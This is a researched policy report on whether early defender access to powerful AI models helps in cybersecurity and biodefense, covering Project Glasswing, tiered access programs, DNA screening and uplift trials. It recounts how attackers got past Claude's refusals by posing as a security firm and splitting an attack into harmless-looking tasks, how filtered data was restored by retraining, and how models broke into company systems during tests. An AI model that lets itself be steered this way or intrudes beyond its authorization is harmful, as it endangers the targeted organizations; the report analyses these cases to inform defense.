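Detecting intruders requires knowing what an attack looks like, but it doesn't require the ability to carry one out. In one Microsoft benchmark, a model reads reports about attackers' methods and writes rules to detect those methods in a network's records. Of the roughly fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks that Epoch AI reviewed, this was the only one explicitly about defense. Published scores therefore measure how well models attack much better than how much they help defenders.

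### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced the AI model Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, a program to give defenders access to it. Finding and exploiting serious flaws had required rare expertise, and the model made both much easier. It found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long and wanted the most important software repaired before then. It also did not yet have safeguards that could block the model's most dangerous outputs.

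The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security organizations. In June it admitted 150 more organizations, including some in power, water and healthcare, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Makers of widely used software thus joined about two months before many of the organizations that depend on it.

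Anthropic reported that by late May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Anyone can read the code of such projects, and volunteers maintain many of them. The model reported 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Security researchers, nearly all from outside firms, assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed 90.6% as real flaws, but only 62.4% as high or critical.

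Maintainers had patched far fewer flaws, 75 of the 530 serious ones Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic pointed out that most of the reports were recent and that some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. It also acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

Companies fixing their own code moved faster because they didn't have to report flaws to outside volunteers and wait for them to find time. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using a weaker model that was already generally available.

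### Why the counts disagree

In October Anthropic published much larger numbers. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), Glasswing had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's open-source scans had added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were of high or critical severity. The figures come from a survey of only some of the partners, and Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher.

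A month later, the security company VulnCheck reported a much bleaker count in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), with only 217 of 37,966 findings marked as fixed. VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

These totals don't conflict because they count different things. Except for the partners' total, the figures below are for Anthropic's own open-source scans as of November 2, 2026.

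| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 129,000 | Verified flaws from Glasswing partners, April to July |
| 37,966 | Every suspected flaw that Claude reported, before any human check |
| 6,376 | Suspected flaws that outside security firms have reviewed |
| 6,009 | Reviewed flaws that those firms confirmed as real |
| 5,087 | Flaws that maintainers have received a report about |
| 629 | Reported flaws for which maintainers have released a patch |
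| 217 | Flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger |

VulnCheck's headline compares the smallest count of fixes with the largest count of findings. Maintainers had never heard about most of the 37,966 findings, so they could hardly have fixed them. A fairer comparison uses Anthropic's dashboard (2026), which shows that maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws reported to them. That is about 12%, still a low share after seven months. The German site KIberblick also compares the two sets of figures in *Glasswing* (2026), and notes that neither includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and quietly fix in their own products. KIberblick runs a flaw-finding service, so it also has an interest in the subject.

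The trend also depends on which count is used. VulnCheck reported only 15 additional fixes between early September and early November, while the total on Anthropic's dashboard rose by 208, from 421 to 629, over roughly the same period. Patrick Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher behind the counts, had already complained about the mismatch in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). The dashboard includes patches from maintainers who never replied to the report, which may explain part of the gap. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) does not define when a ledger entry becomes "fixed", so outsiders can't fully reconcile the numbers.

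VulnCheck's criticism of report quality is stronger. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Anthropic's dashboard gives a "true positive rate" of 94.2%, but this covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms reviewed. The rate also counts a flaw as real even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer does not intend to fix it.

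The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have had a worse experience. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that the lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had published, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor ones, and nine were still awaiting assessment. Curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, so few serious flaws may be left to find in it, but its maintainers still have to spend time on each wrong report.

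Since late October, curl has required reports of minor and moderate flaws to be filed publicly, because so many were arriving. KIberblick says this was a response to the total number of reports, not just Anthropic's. The policy saves the maintainers work but lets attackers read about those flaws before there is a patch.

Anthropic has too few reviewers to check all its findings, so it has sent some straight to maintainers, often because they asked to see everything. By November, about 63% of its reports had arrived this way. Maintainers get the information sooner, but they have to work out which reports are wrong.

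### Whether Mythos Preview was worth withholding

In June, security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. He was suspicious of data in which almost nothing had been patched, and he objected that Anthropic wanted people to trust it without seeing the details.

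Anthropic had partly answered this in its May update, saying that publishing the details of unpatched flaws would put users at risk. That is a good reason to keep each flaw secret until people have installed the patch, but Anthropic could still publish a comparison of how many flaws different models find in the same code for the same money, which would test Schneier's claim.

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence three days after Schneier's post and reached a more mixed conclusion. It combined the cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. Most of these benchmarks measure exploit development, so Epoch AI was confident that the model was a large advance in exploiting flaws.

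It was much less sure about finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded among 21 notable organizations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also brought much new spending, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid to run them as widely. The startup AISLE claimed that even some small models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had publicized, although recognizing a known flaw is easier than finding it in a large program. OpenAI reported in April that its own scanning tool, which ran on less capable models, had already helped fix more than 3,000 serious flaws.

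Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, whose video about Mythos had been one of the more alarming accounts, later responded to the doubters in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* He put the chance that people had overstated the model's abilities at about even.

If Epoch AI is right, Glasswing gave defenders less of a head start in finding flaws than in exploiting them. That somewhat weakens the case for the program, since attackers could already have searched for many of the flaws with commercially available models. But attackers also need to exploit the flaws, and Anthropic had the most reason to restrict access to that capability.

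The head start also matters more against criminals than against powerful states. CEPA's *The Myths of Mythos* argues that countries with major signals-intelligence agencies, which intercept communications, have probably had similar capabilities for years. On that view, the model mainly makes such attacks cheaper, so access controls would mainly hold back people who couldn't afford them before.

### How long the head start lasted

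No single date marks when the public caught up. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April, about two weeks after Glasswing began. Epoch AI judged it close to an early version of Mythos Preview at cybersecurity, but well behind the version the partners were using.

On June 9, two months after the launch of Glasswing, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as the company's first model of this level for general use. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), questions about cybersecurity went to an older, weaker model, so users did not get all of Fable 5's hacking ability. Anthropic also released a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, called Mythos 5.

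On May 22, Anthropic wrote that no developer, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. Eighteen days later, it described its new safeguards as robust enough for a general release.

Governments can also interrupt defenders' access. Days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, wherever they lived. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the company complied by shutting down both models for every customer. The Commerce Department later lifted the order, and Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) says that Anthropic planned to begin restoring access on July 1. A defender that relied on Mythos 5 for its security work could therefore lose access overnight through no fault of its own.

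The public later got access to Claude Opus 5. SecurityWeek reports that, according to Anthropic, the model finds flaws at nearly the same rate as Mythos 5 but is considerably worse at exploiting them. Ordinary users can have it search source code for flaws, but its safeguards block exploit writing and penetration testing. Because anyone can download open-source code, attackers could then search it for flaws about as well as many defenders could.

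Anthropic says it avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks, and the model turned out relatively weak at exploitation. But it still got better at cybersecurity as a by-product of general improvement. Developers may therefore be able to delay a model's skill at exploitation by a generation or so, but not prevent it permanently.

### OpenAI's tiers of access

OpenAI gave many more defenders access. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* announced the program in February 2026, and in April the company began expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this with the roughly 40 organizations that had Mythos Preview. OpenAI checks people's identities and wants to automate the process as far as possible. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says the company does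 not think it practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves."

By May there were three levels, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out:

- Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards.
- Verified defenders could use GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals, for tasks such as reviewing code, analyzing malware and checking patches.
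- A smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialized work such as authorized penetration testing, under closer monitoring.

OpenAI continued to block verified defenders from using its models to steal passwords, hide inside a network or attack other people's systems. From June it also required individuals with access to its most permissive models to protect their accounts against phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving up a password. This addresses the danger that an intruder will take over a trusted person's account.

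OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber to refuse less than GPT-5.5 and did not expect it to be much more capable. The safety of the highest access level therefore depends heavily on whom the company admits and how well it monitors them. An identity check can confirm who a person is, but not that they own the network they want to test. OpenAI says that wider access will require more confidence about both the user and the target.

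Anthropic has since moved toward the same arrangement. Its Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October, and individuals such as independent researchers can apply for the lowest. The Hacker News reports a test of the tiers on 50 simulated attack tasks with Claude Opus 5.5. The safeguards blocked all 50 tasks for a user outside the program, 46 in the lowest tier, which is for defensive work, and none in the middle tier, which also allows authorized penetration testing. The model completed 34 tasks in the middle tier, the same number as with no safeguards.

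The lowest tier therefore withholds most of the offensive ability while allowing much defensive work. In the middle tier, almost all the protection on tasks of this kind comes from vetting users.

Defenders can also benefit from a model without using it directly. In August, Anthropic began running Claude Security on Mythos 5. According to SecurityWeek, customers submit code they own and receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes, which a person must approve. Customers can't ask the model to write an attack. This suits an organization that only wants to find and patch its own flaws, but the list would be just as useful to an attacker who managed to submit someone else's code.

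### What attackers have done with AI

Attackers were using AI before Mythos Preview existed. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organizations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in only for a few important decisions. The attackers had told the model that it was working for a security company, and had divided the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own. The model sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, which slowed the attackers down.

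Withholding the best model from attackers therefore does not stop them from using AI. The attackers in this case used a publicly sold model and got past its refusals by pretending to be defenders, as an intruder might by asking for a security test.

Less public evidence exists about what attackers did after Glasswing began. VulnCheck tracked 442 publicly catalogued flaws that Anthropic had found, and knew of attackers exploiting only two. One was in Ghost, a website publishing program, and the other was in Rejetto HTTP File Server, a file-sharing program. VulnCheck cites this as a reason to doubt that the flaws were as dangerous as Anthropic suggested.

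The number is hard to interpret because a successful program would also result in few attacks on these flaws. It leaves out attacks through any other flaw, including flaws that attackers found with their own AI.

Attackers can use AI to write exploits for public flaws that many people have not yet patched, so they don't have to find new ones. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in the core of Windows. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that, according to the financial firm Moody's, flaws that attackers exploit typically take three months to patch. If a model like this were freely available, an attacker could have an exploit ready months before many organizations were protected.

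By November, the situation seemed to be getting worse, judging by Fortune's headlines. In one, an expert warned of a "vulnpocalypse" after four major US systems broke in six days. What such failures mean for early access depends on their causes, especially on whether anyone got in through a flaw that defenders already knew about.

### Proving that a kind of flaw is absent

Defenders who find flaws one at a time can't be sure that they have found the last one. They can instead try to prove mathematically that a program has no flaws of a certain kind. They first state a property exactly, for example that the program never writes to memory outside the area set aside for it. They then write a proof that the property holds for every input of the kind covered, and another program checks the proof.

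In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written such proofs for 123 open-source libraries (packages of code that other programs reuse). According to their announcement, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, this work used to take experts years. Verifying the core of one operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years.

Proving that code is free of a certain kind of flaw requires less offensive skill than any other way AI can help with cyber defense. The model doesn't have to write an exploit, and the finished proof is of no use to an attacker. The proof also completely covers one kind of flaw in one piece of code, which searching can't do. Writing the proofs can still uncover flaws, and in some cases Claude had to patch bugs before it could prove anything.

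The proofs cover only the properties that someone wrote down. A program proved to handle memory correctly can still let a stranger log in as an administrator. A proof may also cover only some uses of a library. The proof for one library for RISC-V chips shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error, but only if they do one thing at a time and the input is below a set size. If developers change the code, they may need a new proof.

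Much software also still lacks proofs. By November, Anthropic's scans had led to reports of flaws in 680 open-source projects, more than five times the number of libraries with proofs. A proof protects only the people who install the version it covers. For now, proofs are most valuable for small pieces of code that many other programs depend on.

### Did early access lower the risk?

Early access has probably made some software safer. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in its browser, which has millions of users and can update itself. Attackers with a similar model can no longer use those flaws against anyone who has the new version. A Palo Alto Networks release soon after the company joined Glasswing contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

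For open-source software that volunteers maintain, early access has so far mostly moved the bottleneck from finding flaws to checking and fixing them. Maintainers had patched 14% of serious flaws by May. That is close to the lower case in the earlier worked example of a defender's lead, in which attackers who got the same model were almost certain to find a way in. More access to the model would do little by itself to raise the share patched. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits for organizations that help maintainers, partly for patching and for automating patches. The credits are aimed at the right problem, but AI-written patches can introduce new flaws, so someone still has to review them.

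A backlog does not show that early access was a mistake. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April, maintainers would have received just as many reports while attackers searched the same code. Withholding the model from everyone would have delayed the repairs, and other models would have found many of the flaws anyway, in June or later.

The backlog has its own dangers. In November, 4,458 reported flaws had no known patch. Some of those reports are wrong, but anyone who stole the rest would have a list of ways into widely used software. Attackers can probably also find the flaws on their own, since other defenders seem to be doing so. Garrity identified 18 that someone had already patched before Anthropic reported them.

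Defenders who give a model more freedom on a live network take on another risk, since models have broken into real companies' systems during tests by Anthropic and other developers.

Better data could show how much the head start helped. The most useful experiment would be to run a later public model of similar ability, with the same budget, on software from Glasswing partners and on comparable software outside the program. If the model found far fewer serious, unpatched flaws in the partners' software, early access would probably be part of the reason. The researchers would have to account for the partners already being better at security than most, perhaps by also scanning versions of the software from before April 2026.

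Partners would also need to publish how many flaws they had fixed and how long most users took to install the fixes. Anthropic's dashboard shows when a patch exists but not whether anyone is using it. For each serious intrusion, investigators would have to record how it began, whether the intruder used AI, whether a defender already knew about the flaw, and whether a patch was available at the time. A rise in attacks through flaws that defenders had found but not yet fixed would be the clearest sign that fixes were falling too far behind discoveries.

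## Biodefense: which protective work needs the ability to design pathogens

People who defend software have to look for the same flaws as attackers. Much of biodefense, which protects people from natural outbreaks and deliberate attacks, doesn't require the knowledge an attacker would need. The makers of an air filter, for example, don't need to know how to create a worse virus.

### Sorting the work by the hazard it requires

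Planners usually sort defenses by the stage of an outbreak they address. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) uses the headings prevention, detection, attribution (working out who was responsible), readiness and response, and resilience. Sorting the same work by how much hazardous capability it requires is more useful for deciding what to ask of AI.

| Protective work | What it mainly takes | Hazardous capability needed |
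|---|---|---|
| Air filtration, protective equipment, stockpiles | Engineering, manufacturing and planning | Almost none |
| Wastewater monitoring | Genetic sequencing and statistics | Almost none |
| Screening of DNA orders | Recognizing dangerous sequences, even in disguise | Some |
| Vaccine and antibody design | Knowing how a pathogen looks to the immune system | Some |
| Predicting how a pathogen could evolve or evade immunity | Knowing which changes would help the pathogen | Most of it |

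AI can help monitor wastewater without being able to design pathogens. Laboratories read the genetic material in sewage, and a model can compare it with what sewage normally contains and flag an unfamiliar sequence that is becoming more common.

A vaccine designer needs to know which parts of a pathogen the immune system can recognize, and an antibody designer needs to know what will bind to those parts. Neither has to know what would make the pathogen spread faster. But their laboratory work can overlap with an attacker's. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. A model that refused to help anyone grow pathogens could not help them with this step.

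The protective and dangerous capabilities overlap almost completely in predicting how a pathogen could change. If a model ranked possible changes to a virus by how well each would evade existing immunity, vaccine makers could prepare for the worst ones, and an attacker could use the same ranking as a list of goals. The ranking would be like a list of unpatched software flaws, except that vaccine makers need much longer to act on it than software developers do to patch flaws.

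Monitoring pathogens already in circulation can partly substitute for predicting new ones. The World Health Organization recommends strains for flu vaccines based largely on viruses that laboratories have collected from patients. Monitoring gives less warning than a good prediction would and can't prepare anyone for an engineered virus that has not yet appeared, but it also doesn't produce a list of dangerous viruses that don't exist.

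### A safety check that works in both directions

The best-known case of one model being useful for both drug discovery and poison design is the program that Urbina and colleagues used to generate 40,000 potential poisons. Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022) reports that the work followed a request to their company for a conference presentation on how people might misuse its technology.

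The result is less alarming than the number of molecules suggests. Fabio Urbina told Chemistry World that some of the predictions would obviously be false positives. Von Csefalvay (2022) replied in *A different shade of grey* that the world already has plenty of chemical warfare agents, so a program that suggests more adds little to the danger. That argument is fair for attackers who can already make the known agents.

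Neither objection removes the difficulty for developers. The program was dangerous because it could predict toxicity, and it used that same ability to keep harmful molecules out of medicines. Removing the ability would make the program harder to misuse, but it would also make the program recommend toxic drugs more often.

### What Evo 2 left out

Evo 2 is a genome model, which learns from DNA roughly as a language model learns from text. The Arc Institute, a research nonprofit in California, released it with its partners in 2025. They trained it on genomes from all forms of life but excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals, plants and fungi. Because anyone could download the model, they could not rely on vetting users or filtering requests.

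The exclusion worked as intended, and Evo 2 is poor at predicting the genomes of the excluded viruses. Its developers still report strong results for the rest of life, from single molecules to whole genomes, so most biologists lost little. The loss fell mainly on people who study viruses that infect humans, including those who design vaccines against them. Excluding hazardous data may therefore hinder biodefense even when it does little harm to biology as a whole.

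The protection also seems to be only partial. Researchers later retrained Evo 2 on sequences from 110 harmful viruses that infect humans, and it became better at predicting other viral sequences it had not seen. It was also a little better than chance at identifying variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity, although the retraining data included nothing from that virus. Given one variant that escapes and one that doesn't, it would rank them correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

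*The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, from CITP, a technology policy center at Princeton University, describes a broader set of tests called BioRiskEval. These measure how well a model predicts viral genomes, the effects of mutations, and the severity of the disease a virus causes. The researchers tried retraining and also probing (reading information out of a model's internal activity). They warn that some dangerous knowledge can persist in a model despite the filtering, perhaps because viruses share features with the organisms that remain in the data.

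These tests show that filtering is not a secure safeguard, as O'Brien and colleagues also found for language models. They don't show that a retrained Evo 2 would help an attacker much. A model that scores 60% on one task is far from a reliable design tool, though a later model might start out more capable.

### Viruses that infect bacteria

In 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used genome models to design complete bacteriophages (phages), which are viruses that infect bacteria. Doctors may one day use custom phages against antibiotic-resistant bacteria. The Arc Institute's *Evo 2: One Year Later* reports that 16 of the 285 designs tested reproduced and inhibited the growth of their target bacteria without affecting unrelated strains.

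A specialized model succeeded here without a general agent, and the researchers worked with viruses that do not infect human cells. Phage design could therefore continue under much looser controls than work on human viruses.

It also suggests that the general skill of designing a working virus doesn't depend on data about human viruses. Evo 2 lacks information about those particular viruses, so its safety depends on how hard that information is to restore. The phage was a simple case, with only 11 genes, and about 94% of the designs failed. Finding the ones that worked required a laboratory and the skill to test them. For now, the need for laboratory work slows research and makes misuse harder.

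### Repairing the checks on DNA orders

Biologists can order DNA from companies that manufacture it, and many of these companies check whether an order resembles part of a known toxin or pathogen. This check defends against attackers who can design something dangerous but can't make the DNA themselves.

A team led by Microsoft asked whether AI tools could redesign toxic proteins to evade the screening software while keeping their structure and perhaps their function. In Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*, Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, says the tools could do this. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, the team's 2025 paper in *Science*, reports that thousands of the redesigned versions went undetected.

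The team then worked with the makers of the screening software to improve it. In a second trial, according to GlobalSpec, the updated tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences. Both trials relied on computer predictions of what the proteins would do, so a sequence that escaped detection might not produce a working toxin.

This case is the one in biology that most resembles finding and patching a software flaw. The defenders needed an attacker's skill to find the weakness, and they kept the weakness secret until they had a fix. The fix was much easier to distribute than most software patches because only a limited number of companies had to install it. Screening still doesn't protect anyone from suppliers that don't screen, and that problem is partly a matter for government rules.

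General models can now carry out tests of this kind. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that had no safeguards and had not been trained to refuse. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, this version usually found a way past one commercial screening program, though the method was already known and would be inconvenient in practice. The version with safeguards refused the task.

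Five months later, SecureBio found that an early version of a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, rarely refused the same kind of task when OpenAI had switched off the separate filters that normally check requests. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every time. With its filters on, the model had refused throughout. Having two layers of protection therefore helped when one failed, and outside testers found the failure before the public release.

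Screening companies that want to keep up will probably need more hazardous capability in their own tools. Older tools check whether a sequence resembles a known threat, whereas newer ones are built to predict what it would do. This makes dangerous sequences harder to disguise, but a model that is good at recognizing harmful functions also contains some of the information needed to design them. Unlike a vaccine researcher, a screening company needs only a yes or no for most orders, so it can keep the model on its own servers and never show customers the model's reasoning.

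### How much AI helps someone in the laboratory

Whether to restrict a model depends partly on uplift, meaning how much better a person does with the AI than with other available tools. Much of the evidence comes from tests of what models know. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025 by SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, contains difficult questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% overall and beat 94% of the experts on the questions those experts had answered.

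Models have improved since then. In April 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% in SecureBio's testing, higher than any expert who had taken the test. GPT-5.6 Sol reached about 54% that summer. SecureBio described GPT-6.2 Astra's biology results, published on December 2, as mixed changes from earlier models rather than a clear jump.

A high score does not mean that a model can guide someone through an attack. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), measures knowledge relevant to the risk rather than the ability to carry out misuse end to end. It also doesn't measure whether a person can use the answers in hands-on work.

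*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly gave 77 of them access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests turned off. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI.

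Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core tasks. With so few successes, the trial could not measure AI's effect precisely. The results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

Other measurements in the trial were more favorable to AI. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues then combined all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned beforehand and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

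The models often gave wrong answers on tasks that needed exact genetic information, and the novices could not always tell. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but it still couldn't give someone manual dexterity. A smaller 2025 laboratory trial by Romero-Severson and colleagues, with ten novices, also found no statistically significant benefit.

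AI helps novices far more when the whole task takes place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people without a scientific background answered questions, and 47 people with scientific and programming experience did the coding tasks. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it, and beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. But the models did better alone than with the novices, who seem not to have made full use of them.

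Trained biologists may get more out of a model than novices do. In a 2026 Anthropic trial with 33 biologists who had doctorates, those with AI scored an average of 0.64 out of 1 for written plans, against 0.37 for those with only the internet. Even the best plans were not fully workable. A comparable laboratory trial with experienced biologists would be more informative than another with novices, because experts already have the practical skills whose absence held the novices back. No such trial seems to have been published as of late 2026.

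These trials mostly tested models that are now out of date. Anthropic said in August that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift. Outsiders cannot easily assess the evidence for such judgments. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* objects that Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risk relied largely on subjective evidence, and that the company had not disclosed any independent assessment of it.

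If experts gain the most from a capable model, it could help vaccine designers more than it helps untrained attackers, because most vaccine designers are experts with laboratories. That would be good for biodefense, but the model could also give more help to expert attackers, such as scientists in a state weapons program.

### How biologists get access

Anthropic released Fable 5 with nearly all biology questions blocked. Classifiers checked requests and answers, and passed these questions to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability. Anthropic knew this would frustrate many people with harmless questions, but the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. In August it retrained the classifiers, which then blocked about 85% fewer biology requests.

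The change mainly helped patients, students and doctors. The public version of Fable 5 still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional researchers could not use it for much of their work. Anthropic offers them versions of its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser restrictions on biology through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. In 2025, Anthropic said that it vetted users for an earlier exemption by hand, looking at whether their organization was legitimate, followed its policies and kept its information secure.

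OpenAI has built its program around GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research. Companies need approved research projects and a governance review by OpenAI's standards, and government and public-health teams apply for access. In May 2026, *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced a further program for biodefense. Its users include Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which works on medical countermeasures, and Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens DNA orders. OpenAI followed with a successor model, GPT-Rosalind-6, in October, and the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists trust-based access among its safeguards.

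Much of the work OpenAI wants to support, such as modeling epidemics and detecting outbreaks early, needs little hazardous capability. Vetting people for that work takes up their time and protects hardly anyone. It would make more sense to let public-health departments use an ordinary model for such tasks and save careful checks for people who need help with virology.

Careful checks can also miss the most skilled attackers. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported weapons development. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) mentions five cases Anthropic disclosed in which users hid their country while asking for help making pathogens or toxins more dangerous. A doctorate shows that someone can do the research,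 but not what they want it for. Developers therefore also need to monitor what approved users do and check that each user's institution would know if one of its scientists were misusing the model.

### Why a head start is worth less than in software

A vaccine can't be distributed overnight like a browser update. Researchers have to design it, test it on people and manufacture it, and then someone has to deliver and inject each dose. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development and now has access to GPT-Rosalind, wants to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. That would be extremely fast by past standards.

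A hundred days is still a long time to wait for a vaccine in an epidemic. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that doctors notice an outbreak at 100 cases and that the total doubles every week. When the vaccine arrived 100 days later, there would be about 2 million cases. If filters, masks and other barriers slowed the doubling to once every two weeks, there would be about 14,000. If the total still doubled every week but doctors noticed the outbreak 30 days earlier, there would be about a twentieth as many cases when the vaccine arrived.

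Another advantage of barriers is that they don't depend on guessing the threat correctly. A vaccine may fail against a pathogen that someone has altered to evade it, as the vaccinated mice in the Australian mousepox accident showed. A good filter catches particles of a certain size whatever virus they carry. Like a mathematical proof that a program has no flaws of a certain kind, it protects against one class of threat but not others. Air filters do nothing about a disease that spreads through food or insect bites.

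The disadvantage of barriers is that somebody has to make and install them. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, argue that AI helps attackers faster than defenders because models improve much more quickly than anyone can build physical defenses. This is a strong reason to start building early. But the argument applies less to attackers who also have to work in a laboratory, and the trials with novices suggest that laboratory work is still a serious obstacle.

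### How much of biodefense can avoid the hazard

A large part of biodefense does not need a dangerous capability, contrary to the premise of the argument against relying on early AI. People could improve ventilation, stockpile protective equipment and monitor sewage without a model that can design pathogens. These measures would slow an outbreak from any source, including one started by an unauthorized AI.

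AI also adds least to this part of the work. It can help design cheaper filters or decide which buildings need them first, but money and labor are bigger obstacles than a lack of ideas. People hope for dramatic gains from AI mainly in vaccines and drugs, where some of the hazard is unavoidable. Specialized models can reduce that hazard, because a tool that designs an antibody to fit a known target doesn't need information about how to make a virus spread.

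More biological research means more chances of an accident, even if everyone has good intentions. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, predicts that AI will increase the number of people doing ambitious biology, including some in laboratories with poor safety procedures. Developers can't prevent these accidents by vetting users for malice, so they would also have to ask about laboratory safety.

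Predicting how pathogens could evade immunity is the part of biodefense that is hard to separate from the hazard. But few groups need to make these predictions, and they don't need them for every pathogen. A government could confine the work to a few secure laboratories and share the resulting vaccines rather than the predictions. The vaccines would still reveal something about which threats the laboratories feared, but much less than the full list of predictions would.

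Restricting advanced virology models therefore weakens biodefense less than a similar restriction on flaw-finding models would weaken cyber defense. A software maker that can't search for flaws has few other ways to protect its users, whereas a country without the best predictions of viral evolution can still filter its air and monitor its sewage for pathogens. It has to pay for these measures before an outbreak begins, though, and a government that restricts the models without putting these measures in place loses one defense without replacing it.

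## AI research: whether safety work can be sped up without speeding up everything

Much of biodefense needs no dangerous capability, but this is true of much less alignment research. As Leike noted, most alignment research closely resembles the work of making AI more capable, so an AI that could do one well could probably do most of the other.

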